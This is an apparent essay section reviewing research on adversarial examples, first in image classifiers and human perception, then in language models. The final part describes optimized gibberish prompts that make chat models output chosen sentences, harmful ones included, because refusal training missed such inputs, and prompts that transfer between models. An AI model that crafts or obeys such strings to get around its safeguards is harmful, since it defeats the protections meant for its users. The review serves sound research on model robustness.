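$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

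The program takes a batch of labelled photographs and alters them to fool the current network. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered photographs their original labels. It repeats both steps with each new batch, making new alterations against the adjusted network because changes that fooled an earlier version may no longer work.

Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by including attacked images in its training. When the network still misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was 81.4%. Training on attacked images remains the leading defence, and developers now often add pictures made by image generators to the training data.

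Crawford and colleagues reported that adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, raised robust accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. A drop like this is expected on Ilyas and colleagues' account, because the network has to give up patterns that were helping it. The protection also weakens when the attacker can make larger changes than the network was trained to handle. With a limit of 16/255, robust accuracy was only 14.2%.

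The two networks had the same design and learned from the same photographs, so a good deal of the weakness comes from what developers train a network to do, not from anything unavoidable in how it processes a picture. But adversarial training leaves much of the weakness in place, and it is still unclear whether better versions could remove the rest.

### More features than dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. Researchers often picture a feature inside a network as a direction. If a layer produces two numbers, its activity can be drawn on a flat sheet, where north might represent "fur" and east "wheels". Because these directions are at right angles, more fur doesn't change the reading for wheels.

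Three features can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. The network could space them evenly, 120 degrees apart, but then turning one feature fully on changes the reading for each of the others by $\cos 120° = -0.5$. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted readings are called interference. Networks can tolerate interference because most pictures contain only a few of the things the network can represent, and the network can learn to ignore weak readings.

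An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary pictures don't contain. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.1, and an attack turns each of them on by 0.1. The gibbon reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if the picture contained a gibbon. Many small contributions inside the network have added up to a large error. This would also explain why the added pattern looks like noise, since the pattern is a mixture of many features that have nothing to do with gibbons.

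Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Such networks pack features more tightly when each feature appears less often, so the researchers could control the packing by changing how often features appeared. Vulnerability generally rose with tighter packing, but it dipped where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. When the researchers tested the reverse effect, adversarial training made the networks pack features less tightly.

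Gorton and Lewis could test only the reverse direction in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody knows how to set the amount of packing in a real network. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less packing. They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by turning on many features at once. They acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that superposition may be only one of several causes.

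In a follow-up by another group, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the packing more directly. They built toy classifiers in which they could calculate the most damaging change from the angles between features, and real attacks pointed in almost exactly the calculated direction. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempts at each attack size succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The angles also affected whether attacks on one network worked on another. Only 5% did when the training data allowed the networks to arrange their features differently, but 98% did when the data forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

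The results for image classifiers are less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues forced CIFAR-10 classifiers to represent ten classes in only two dimensions just before the final answer. The overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. When the classifiers had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Those attacks might have worked because of interference in earlier layers, which the study did not measure, or for another reason. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

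If superposition is the main cause, the difference from people is mostly incidental. A network could represent exactly the features that people use, including whiskers and ears, and be open to attack only because it stores them in overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another. This would weaken the support that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment gives premise 3, since a brittle feature could be one that people also see. Premise 2 would also mislead here, because the failure would reveal a problem with how the network stores features, not what it has learned about pandas.

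### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all pictures that a network would confidently call a cat, whether or not they look like cats. To sample this set, they start with random static and adjust it step by step until the network gives "cat" a probability above 0.9. They repeat this many times and measure how many directions the resulting pictures vary in.

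Their main measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$, then

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure gives 50 for pictures that vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others. It gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 0% robust accuracy. For the photographs in any one class, it gave about 10, and a different measure gave about 20.

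A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to nearly every picture, including pictures of dogs. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues treat the "cat" set as an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space with $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is then roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

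where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first part counts the directions in which the ellipsoid is completely flat, since it can't reach towards the picture in any of those. With $D = 3{,}072$, this part is about 509 when $d$ is 20 and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. The second part is what remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the picture in the directions it does cover. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rises.

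The formula predicts the trend better than the size of real attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, far less than 50, so real networks are evidently even more fragile than the ellipsoid.

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. In the more robust networks, the sets for "cat" and the other classes had fewer dimensions and were further from random static. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. The participation ratio, which estimates that number, was about 250 in the most robust networks. Most of the pictures sampled from these networks still looked like static, but a few looked like horses, dogs or deer.

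The 0.9 threshold may exaggerate this trend. Standard networks often give ordinary photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, but robust networks give correctly labelled photographs only 0.6 to 0.7. The threshold therefore selects unusually strong examples for a robust network and fairly typical ones for a standard network. Adversarial training might also reduce both the dimension and the vulnerability without one causing the other.

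The researchers found the same pattern in CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They searched for pictures that matched "a photo of a bedroom" and pictures that matched a string of random letters. Both sets had participation ratios above 135,000, out of 150,528, and the samples from both looked like static. The search required a match score of 0.6, while real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description. The experiment therefore tested extreme pictures built to match a text, and it doesn't show how CLIP responds to photographs of bedrooms or that it can't tell a bedroom from gibberish.

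### Are photographs a fair comparison?

The figure of 10 or 20 dimensions comes from photographs in CIFAR-10, so contrasting it with 3,060 does not compare what people accept as a cat with what networks accept. Salvatore and colleagues did not ask people which pictures they would call cats. People accept drawings, silhouettes and cats behind dirty windows, few of which will be in CIFAR-10.

The set of pictures that people accept must be much larger than the set of photographs. Most people would presumably still say "cat" if static replaced the half of a photograph that doesn't contain the cat. The static contains 1,536 numbers that can vary freely, so the variations of this one picture alone have a participation ratio of about 1,536. In adversarial examples, people also still call the panda a panda whichever pixels the attacker changes, so the set they accept must extend at least slightly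 in every direction.

The higher figure also depends on the method. With a fragile network, the search only has to change the static slightly before the network classifies it as a cat, so the samples are still almost pure static, which varies in nearly every direction regardless of what the network has learned. A search that started from photographs of dogs would probably have produced a much lower figure.

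Even so, networks confidently give the label "cat" to vast numbers of pictures that look like static, and it is hard to believe that people would do the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to make no mistakes on random static, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, but a single attack step could still alter static so that the network gave a confident wrong answer. The lack of a "none of these" option therefore doesn't fully explain these errors.

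If people really do reject these pictures, then networks and people differ in what they include in the category, which is a deeper difference than an awkward way of storing features. The pictures are weaker evidence for premise 4, that the difference is one of kind, because the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250 across networks that differed mainly in design and training. In the few classes where it fell furthest, some of the samples began to look like animals.

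## Whether people can be fooled by the same images

Premise 1 of the argument is that attacks find inputs on which the model fails and people do not. Since 2018, several groups have shown adversarial images to volunteers to test whether people fail on them too. The results depend heavily on the task, since a person may be able to guess a machine's mistake without making it.

### Guessing the machine's label

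Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most with about 200 participants recruited online. The first four used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that another team had evolved by computer until AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, confidently gave them labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". In the first experiment, participants were told that a machine had labelled each image, and they chose between its label and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

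The "bagel" picture is a round golden blob, so people could have ruled out "pinwheel" by colour alone. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice on 71% of the pictures. In the third experiment, volunteers saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them beat chance. A fourth group chose from the same labels but was asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine, and 90% beat chance.

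The other experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. At least 81% of people did better than chance in each experiment.

People can evidently see something of what the networks respond to. But Wichmann and Geirhos point out that anticipating a network's answer is very different from being fooled by the attack. Someone who guesses that a toddler will call the moon a ball has not mistaken the moon for a ball. In the digit experiment, the volunteers had to say which digit they would pick if they couldn't give their first impression, so the question presupposed that the attack had not worked on them.

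Zhou and Firestone accept much of this. They think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the pictures, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. Their main defence is that a classifier has to choose a label from its list, whereas people can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. The label "bagel" may mean only that it fits the golden blob better than the other labels do.

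### How much people agreed with the machine

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than the figures above suggest. The share of people who beat chance doesn't show by how much they beat it. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a blindfolded person would match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. The probability that a blindfolded person gets $k$ matches is

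$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

Someone guessing at random has about a 37% chance of exactly one match and a 26% chance of two or more. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% gives about 45%, so nearly half of a group guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the machine.

Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often the average person chose the machine's label:

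| What people saw | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
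| Photographs with a noisy patch | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement of 10% is still almost five times chance. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. On others, people seemed to use a colour or a curve to narrow down the options.

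Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by offering volunteers several labels that shared the picture's obvious feature. For example, the network called a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, and volunteers chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten pictures, volunteers agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the rival labels were chosen this way and 49.8% of the time when they were random. Random guessing would give 25% agreement. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels. The researchers picked the rival labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is closer to a worst case than to a typical figure.

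Their other four experiments varied the pictures. When they replaced the ten pictures with the least convincing ones that the same method had produced for the same classes, agreement fell below chance. Agreement was at chance for some of the patterns that fooled a digit classifier, and for static that the researchers generated to fool two networks.

Those pictures may have exploited only the quirks of a single network, so in the last experiment the researchers used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. Two networks chosen at random agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the rival labels were hard. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for this kind of image. Networks confidently report objects that people do not see, although people can sometimes guess which objects the networks report.

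### Altering people's own answers

A stricter test is whether a perturbation designed for networks can change what a person reports seeing. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran this test under conditions that favored the attack. They computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to work on another system. Some of the networks also had an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, which made the attack less likely to rely on detail that people can't see. The 38 volunteers saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing. They pressed a button to choose one of two classes, such as "cat" or "dog".

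Any noise might make a briefly glimpsed picture harder to recognise. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation had the same amount of noise but was no longer an effective attack, changing the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. The volunteers tended to make more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Their accuracy was lower than in the control in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one volunteer working on one pair of classes.

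In another condition, neither of the answers on offer was right. For example, the volunteers might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

The effect on accuracy was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors rose 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. The paper seems to use the same data, so it isn't an independent replication.

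People without a time limit generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that their networks lacked, and it may use them to correct a first impression when it has more time. Or people with more time may still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks without feedback can't help researchers find.

### "Which image is more cat-like?"

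The study that Google DeepMind announced in January 2024 removed the time limit. Volunteers saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, such as a vase of flowers. Perturbations made networks classify one copy as a cat and the other as a truck. The volunteers had to say which was more cat-like. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) acknowledge in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that neither copy looks anything like a cat, and report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

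Still, people chose the "cat" copy slightly more than half the time. When asked which copy looked more like a truck, they leaned towards the other one. Only the question had changed, so it is unlikely that they were just picking the sharper or more distorted copy.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that people gave the attack's target answer 52% of the time when the perturbations were smallest, changing each colour value by at most 2 of its 256 levels. A network that wasn't used to design the perturbations gave that answer 85.3% of the time. A person could score 52% by following the perturbation on four trials out of 100 and guessing on the rest. Averaged over limits from 2 to 16 levels, people leaned towards the target answer by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

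*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at a limit of 8/255. Still, volunteers in the Google DeepMind study made relatively few errors when they had to say what a single picture showed, even at 16 levels.

Nobody in the study mistook a vase for a cat, but the results complicate the idea that networks use evidence people can't see. It seems that people faintly pick up some of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, and that the vase's obvious shape normally outweighs them. If so, people and networks differ partly in how much weight they give to the same evidence.

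The type of network used to make the perturbations also affected people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which analyse a picture by combining small neighbouring patches, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Volunteers saw one perturbation from each type, both aimed at the same class, and more often said that the self-attention version looked like that class. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects.

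### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks had much larger effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab. Perturbations designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. When they were designed on an adversarially trained network, at the largest size in the study's main range, about 90% of people's reports no longer matched the original animal.

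The researchers could also steer people towards an animal chosen in advance. People reported that animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the animal, with the same limit on the total change, had no such effect. Images made to disrupt people's answers worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the disruption doesn't seem to depend on rushing people.

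Adversarial training probably helps because it makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns. An attack then has to alter stronger patterns to change the network's answer, and people are more likely to use those patterns too.

The size limit was 30, measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The pictures contained 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of this size spread evenly over all of them would move each one by

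$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 of the 256 levels. The attack can also concentrate the change, for example by moving a tenth of the numbers by about 62 levels each and leaving the rest alone. On the same measure, the panda's perturbation would be about 2.7. Gaziv and colleagues still consider 30 small, because random noise of that size doesn't change people's answers and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart.

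These people may not have been wrong. If a perturbation gives a picture of a dog enough frog-like features that most people report a frog, "frog" may be a fair description of the new picture. In the 2018 study, people with more time generally gave the original answer, so the researchers could say that the hurried volunteers had made mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues found no such recovery at 800 milliseconds.

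I think the experiment is better evidence that people resemble robust networks than that people make errors. A perturbation designed on one robust network changed the answers of both people and a second robust network, although people typically needed a change about twice as large for the same effect. When an ordinary network replaced the robust ones, the gap between network and people was enormous.

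### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos think that researchers use the word "adversarial" too loosely. On the standard definition, a tiny change to almost any picture can make a model give it almost any wrong label the attacker chooses. They changed each colour value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range and got ResNet-50 to label it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small will make a person see the bananas as a crocodile.

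They say they would love to be proved wrong. In a convincing demonstration, they say, people would choose between "banana" and "crocodile" while looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. No colour value could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 256 levels.

People make many other visual mistakes, but Wichmann and Geirhos do not count these as adversarial. Some unaltered photographs are hard to recognise, and some images are ambiguous, like the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Visual illusions make people see something that differs from reality, but they rely on special arrangements of shapes or a particular viewing angle. The attack on ResNet-50 doesn't need a special photograph, but nobody can turn an arbitrary photograph into the duck-rabbit by adjusting its colours by 1%.

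Wichmann and Geirhos object when people cite the 2018 study as proof that humans have adversarial examples. The volunteers were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, and they had to tell apart similar things, such as broccoli and cabbage. The pictures were also large enough to extend into peripheral vision, where eyesight is less sharp. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect, but they don't think the study tested how people normally recognise objects.

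No study appears to have met the challenge so far. The closest experiments each satisfy only part of it:

| Test | Size of the change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 levels, or 40 when neither answer was right | 63 or 71 ms | More errors than with the upside-down perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Up to 2 levels in the smallest version | Unlimited | 52% chose the attack's answer, against 50% by chance |
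| Gaziv and colleagues | About 20 levels if spread evenly | 200 ms | About 90% of reports changed, and 60% matched a chosen class |
| Crocodile conjecture | Up to about 2.5 levels | At least 100 to 200 ms | No known success |

Gaziv and colleagues limited their perturbations to a Euclidean size of 30. Changing every number in one of their pictures by 1% gives a size of about 3.9, so their limit was nearly eight times as large. The smallest perturbations in the Google DeepMind study were within the conjecture's limit, but people still saw the vase.

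Wichmann and Geirhos admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. Researchers can't search a brain for weak points the way they search a network, so the lack of a known human example is fairly weak evidence. They support the conjecture by arguing that people recognise objects largely by shape, and that a tiny change in colour can't alter an outline much. This seems plausible to me for bananas and crocodiles, and the experiments so far give no reason to doubt it.

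### Setting models against each other

The dispute over whether people are wrong about the altered dog arises because an adversarial example needs a right answer. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) avoids this problem by using images built so that two models label them differently. If one model labels an image a 3 and the other labels it a 7, people can't agree with both, so their answer counts against at least one model.

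Ordinary test pictures do a poor job of telling good models apart because the models nearly always agree on them. Suppose owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. One network might distinguish pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the photograph, and another by the animals themselves. Both could do well on ordinary photographs, and the one relying on camera traces could even be more accurate.

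To build a controversial stimulus, a program starts with random static and adjusts it to raise a score. In its simplest form, the score for a picture $x$ is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(7 \mid x)\,\}$$

Here $p_A(3 \mid x)$ is the probability that model A gives to 3, and $p_B(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that model B gives to 7. The score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only if both probabilities are high. The search can fail, for instance if the two models classify every picture the same way.

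Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits by showing 30 people 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones. The volunteers rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could report several digits or none, so they didn't have to choose a label for nonsense.

When the program made images that two ordinary classifiers labeled differently, the images usually looked meaningless to people. Training one of the classifiers to reject pictures without digits didn't change this. When one classifier had undergone a form of adversarial training, the images showed traces of real digits, and people tended to agree with that classifier.

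The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what pictures of each digit look like and then selects the digit that best accounts for a given picture. In a second experiment, with small colour photographs, the best model combined this approach with ordinary classification, which learns only which label goes with which picture. No model fully explained people's answers in either experiment.

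### Robust classifiers against people

Classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to recognise nonsense, so they might agree with people about objects even if they handle meaningless pictures badly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore used an image generator to build controversial stimuli that each contained something like an object. They used four adversarially trained classifiers, which still labelled 42% to 62% of photographs correctly under strong attack with a limit of 4/255, more than the crocodile conjecture allows.

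For every pair of classifiers, the researchers searched for pictures that one classifier labeled, say, "lion" and the other labeled "race car". This produced 1,008 pictures covering eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures built to involve it, which is no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

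These figures make the classifiers look worse than they generally are, because of how the researchers chose the pictures. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. If people agree with one classifier 60% of the time, they agree with the other 40%. The average over a pair is therefore always 50%, however good or bad the classifiers are, and so is the average over all four.

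The experiment could have found a difference between the classifiers. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences matched those of one classifier, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own pictures, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real data, none of the four stood out. This shows that none of them has captured people's categories, but the average score of 50% is not an estimate of how often they agree with people on other pictures.

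Each classifier did better on the pictures built to divide the other three, matching people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. For an even fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making or choosing the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers were a little over halfway between chance and the agreement between two people.

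Even in this comparison, the gap of 14 percentage points may be larger than it would be on ordinary photographs. The pictures were selected for how they divided robust classifiers, without regard to whether they divided people. The 17 new classifiers had similar training, so the same pictures may have been difficult for them too, and they agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. But all 17 fell short of the human level, so a few odd classifiers can't explain the gap.

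Among these 17 classifiers, the ones more resistant to attacks did not agree with people more closely, and neither did the larger or more accurate ones. This is unsurprising, because adversarial training doesn't directly determine where "lion" should end and "race car" begin in pictures very unlike any photograph. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a robust network can be good at finding changes that affect people, but it can still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from where people do.

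So the comparison does not weaken premise 4, that the difference is one of kind. But all 17 classifiers learned by much the same method. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which did best on the digits and small photographs. Other research has found that these classifiers' errors on distorted pictures resemble people's. No one yet knows how well they would match people on controversial versions of larger photographs.

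## Text that language models act on and people cannot read

Attackers can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, because each token is a separate entry in the model's vocabulary, with nothing in between. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that readers can see any change to a written word or character. Some researchers have tried to make a text version of the altered panda image by changing single letters or swapping words for synonyms, but the new text often means something different.

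Adversarial images make a model fail through changes that people may not notice. A model responds to text unlike a human when it acts on words that mean nothing to a reader or mean something different to them.

Most possible strings are unreadable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of different strings of 20 tokens is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

and very few of them are sentences. A program that searches for a string with a particular effect, and doesn't care whether people can read it, will therefore almost always find gibberish. The gibberish alone is weak evidence that the model thinks strangely.

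The model might understand language differently from people, or it might only take in text differently. A telegraph operator can follow clicks that mean nothing to anyone else, but that doesn't mean the operator understands English differently.

### Nonsense with a predictable effect

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, built strings of 20 tokens to make four chat models produce sentences chosen in advance. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful text. Between 13% and 81% of the strings worked, depending on the model and the collection. Short targets were much easier to produce. For the smaller of the two Vicuna models, 91% of the strings worked for targets of up to 10 tokens, and fewer than 20% for targets of more than 22. Harmful sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones, which suggests that refusal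 training had not covered inputs of this kind.

The strings were less random than they looked. One that produced a sentence about a street in Minneapolis contained the words "Minnesota" and "Road". Some of the strings that failed came close. One was meant to produce a sentence about an album by a Russian pop group, but produced one about an album of the same name by a different Russian band. In another failure, the model replied that the message seemed cryptic and tried to interpret it, as a person might.

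But the strings were fragile. Their success rate fell below 20% when Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token, and below 3% when they removed the punctuation. People can usually understand a sentence that is missing a word, and almost always one that is missing its commas.

Other strings stand in for a whole instruction. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that they could replace many ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that had a similar effect, and that these "evil twins" often worked on other models too. To measure how well a twin $p$ matches the original prompt $p^*$, the researchers sample $n$ replies $d_1, \dots, d_n$ to the original and compare how probable each reply is after the two prompts:

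$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\right]$$

A result near zero means the model is about equally likely to give those replies to either prompt. If every reply were half as likely after the twin, the result would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

A later study, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), used the same measure to find out which tokens matter, by deleting each one in turn and recording how much the model's behaviour changed. One token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was often the final punctuation mark. Nouns also mattered a lot. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the full stop scored 14.80 and "Tom" scored 7.65. In the unreadable twin of that sentence, the full stop scored 16.23 and the next most influential word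 scored 2.75.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they process such text separately. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports differences between machine-made and human-written prompts at every stage of processing, and suggests that the model has developed a distinct pathway for unnatural text. The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues supports this only in part. Simple classifiers could distinguish readable from unreadable prompts using a small part of a model's internal activity. But in most layers, switching off the parts that best separated the two kinds of prompt disrupted readable prompts about as much as unreadable ones. If unreadable prompts had their own pathway, they should have been disrupted more.

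### Learning from scrambled instructions

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unreadable strings can carry meaning from one model to another. The researchers made an unreadable version of a text by searching for a string that models could translate back into the original. They then gave models the string, followed by a readable question about its content.

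One set of texts contained invented facts, such as a company called EcoGardens launching a packaging initiative, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. For comparison, the researchers also tested the original words in random order with stray characters added. These are the average scores of five models that had played no part in making the strings:

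| Text before the question | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Readable original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with stray characters | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string | 80% | 54% |

To see how the models managed this, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured the change in a model's internal state. The tokens with the largest effect generally came from the original text, and the rest had little effect. The model also seemed to recover the original word order. In a string made from a problem about a man selling geckos, "Brandon" came after "sold", but the words decoded from the model's middle layers put "Brandon" first. The question also helped. As the model read it, its internal representation of the string became more like its representation of the original.

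This is less alien than it looks, because people reading a text message full of typos also skip the junk and use the topic to guess what the sender meant. The strings kept many words from the originals, and results were much worse when Duan and colleagues kept those words out. The models therefore appear to handle very noisy English well, and the study gives little reason to think that they share a secret language. But filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the models did much worse on shuffled text that also contained the original words. Something in the order of the words or in the added tokens must have helped.

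Duan and colleagues also used unreadable strings to train models. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, shortened the instructions, and replaced each one with an unreadable version, leaving the answers readable. Another model then compared replies from assistants trained on these pairs with replies from assistants trained on the readable instructions. The assistants trained on unreadable instructions won 49.78% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

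It's tempting to conclude that the scrambled instructions taught the models as much as the readable ones. But a pretrained model can learn a lot about being an assistant from the answers alone. Duan and colleagues therefore trained further copies with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions at all. These copies did much worse in the head-to-head comparisons, but the gap was often smaller on a collection of question-answering and reasoning tests:

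| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Scrambled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Gemma-2-9B scored only 2.3 percentage points lower without the instructions, so scrambling them couldn't have lowered its score much. The result for Llama-3-70B is more convincing, because its score fell 12.9 points without instructions and only 1.2 with scrambled ones.

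Models also get better at reading such strings with practice, much as people get better at reading a colleague's bad handwriting. After training on scrambled arithmetic problems, they solved 31.8% of new scrambled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones.

### Obeying the text or reacting to it

Text could also affect a model without giving it any information, as a loud noise can make someone drop a plate. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that were unrelated to the questions that followed but still changed the answers. Some of these prompts were readable, while others were gibberish apart from a few English words about how to present the final answer.

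On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, got 54.4% right with a readable but irrelevant prompt and 55.2% with gibberish. It got 41.1% with the best of several standard prompts. The few English words left in the gibberish may explain part of the improvement with gibberish. The two smallest models got little or no benefit from gibberish.

The results were different when Batorski and colleagues tried to make the models choose option A every time. Readable but irrelevant prompts, which used themes such as being first, made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. Gibberish was also less effective on the other three models. It seems that a meaningless prompt can change how well a model answers, but getting one specific answer usually takes words whose meaning relates to that answer.

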